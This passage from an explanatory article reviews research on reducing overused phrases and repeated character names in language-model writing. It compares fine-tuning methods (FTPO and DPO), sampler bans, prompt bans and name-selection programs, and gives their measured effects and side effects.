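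| Training | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality (originally 67.8) | Variety of vocabulary (originally 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Training damaged Llama 3.3 70B more easily, so the researchers restricted FTPO to the final layer, and it removed only 66% of the phrases. These results show that training can weaken many verbal tics without much harm to the rest of the model's writing. They don't show how the model acquired the tics, because a program chose the rejected words from frequency counts, and the method works the same way wherever the tics came from.

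Banning a list of phrases also removes legitimate uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, banning goblins would remove 18 tics and 2 legitimate mentions, but banning frogs would remove 3 tics and 47 legitimate mentions. The same is true of sentence patterns. The sampler can remove every "It's not X, it's Y", but the study of the Mandarin version found that nearly half of the commercial models' uses were justified.

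Paech and colleagues reduce this problem with a soft ban, which multiplies the token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most probable word, "mural", 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the ban lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.0099. The sampler considers only words at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one, so it still excludes "mural" and chooses "tapestry".

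At s = 0.4, the soft ban removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them. However, it keeps a listed word only where the model has no good alternative, so it would probably remove "goblin" from a fantasy story that could equally well feature a troll.

### Why forbidding a word hides the habit

The easiest repair is an instruction, like the ban on creatures that OpenAI added to Codex. An instruction changes the input but not the model's weights, so the tendency returns when someone removes the instruction. Instructions may be unreliable even while in place. Freeburg found that GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes despite an explicit ban.

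*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a model was told not to use a word, but that word was still its most likely answer. In 40% of these failures, the instruction had lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points, but later layers of the network raised it enough to outweigh the reduction. The instruction had made little difference in another 33%, and naming the word had made it more likely in the remaining 27%. These percentages cover only failures, so they don't show how often such instructions fail. The suggested remedy is to describe what the model should write without naming the word to avoid.

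In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that forbidding a concept made it more accessible to models immediately afterwards. The effect grew when they added longer or more meaningful text between the instruction and the test. Long coding sessions add a lot of text after the instructions, so a ban on goblins might weaken as a session goes on, though the experiment did not test that.

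### When one favourite replaces another

Paech and colleagues counted only the phrases on their lists, so they could not tell whether the models had started overusing other phrases instead. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measured how much this happens with names. They collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models and compared several ways of reducing repetition.

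Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If there are N characters and name i belongs to cᵢ of them, this probability is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The sum splits into two parts, one for names that made up at least 2% of the model's characters before the repair and one for all other names. Suppose a model names 100 characters, including 20 Elaras and 10 Eliases, and repeats no other name. The probability that two characters picked at random share a name is (20 × 19 + 10 × 9) / (100 × 99), or 4.7%. If a ban removes both names but the model now names 15 of the 100 characters Hemlock, the first part falls to zero and the second rises to 2.1%. A measure that counted only the banned names would miss this new repetition.

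The table gives the averages for 19 models. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom names its characters.

| Repair | Old favourites | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Prompt that bans the model's 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Second model that reviews names and limits their reuse | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Program that picks from candidate names | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

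Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banning names cut total repetition by 78%. New favourites made up for only about a sixth of the repetition removed, so the paper's claim that a ban merely displaces repetition is overstated.

Banning some names would make the others more common even if the model acquired no new preferences. Suppose the banned names had belonged to a share k of all characters, and the model spread those characters over its other names in proportion to how common they already were. Each other name would then become 1/(1 − k) times as common, and repetition among them would grow by the square of that factor. This would explain the observed growth of about fivefold if the banned names had covered a little over half of all characters.

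But the ban also changed the kind of names models used. The share of characters with a name in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. One Gemma model named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B named far more characters when given the list, and produced 78 Zorvaths and 73 Zephyrines. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models.

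Changing the weights doesn't prevent displacement either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that a Gemma model trained with FTPO avoided the listed names, but other names became more common. The model also repeated its English sentence openings half as much as before, but its most common Spanish opening remained.

In the most successful repair, the model writes a story with placeholders for names, then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. A program rejects names that were common before the repair or have become common during the run. This cut repetition by 95% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. In a small blind test, three readers showed no significant preference between the names in these stories and those in ordinary ones. The method may overcorrect, because it allows less reuse of names than human fiction contains.

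Most of the improvement came before the program rejected anything. Repetition fell by 89% when the program only picked a set according to the model's stated probabilities. The models could therefore still produce a wider range of names after training, but ordinary requests kept producing the same few. The experiment can't show which training stage made those few names the most likely.

### The repairs compared

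| Repair | Where it acts | Measured effect | Side effect | What it implies about cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a direction | Reward model | Penalty for hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero | For sycophancy, lost useful agreement | The bias was in the scores, but its origin is unknown |
| Length penalty | Reward signal | Answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens | More confidence and less factual accuracy | A developer's correction can create a habit |
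| Filtering overused words | SFT examples | No published trial | Unknown | Would test the examples directly |
| Annotation | Pretraining text and SFT | Prevented 56% to 85% of the loss of story diversity | Requires new pretraining | Example answers alone can reduce variety |
| Antislop sampler | Output | Removed all listed phrases | 69% to 96% slower, and a full ban removes legitimate uses | Nothing |
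| FTPO | Finished model's weights | Removed 66% to 92% of listed phrases | New favourite names | Nothing about origin |
| Banning names | Prompt | Cut repetition by 78% | New favourites and fewer real names | Nothing about origin |
| Choosing among candidate names | Output | Cut repetition by 95% | 3.3 times the tokens | The model still had other names available |
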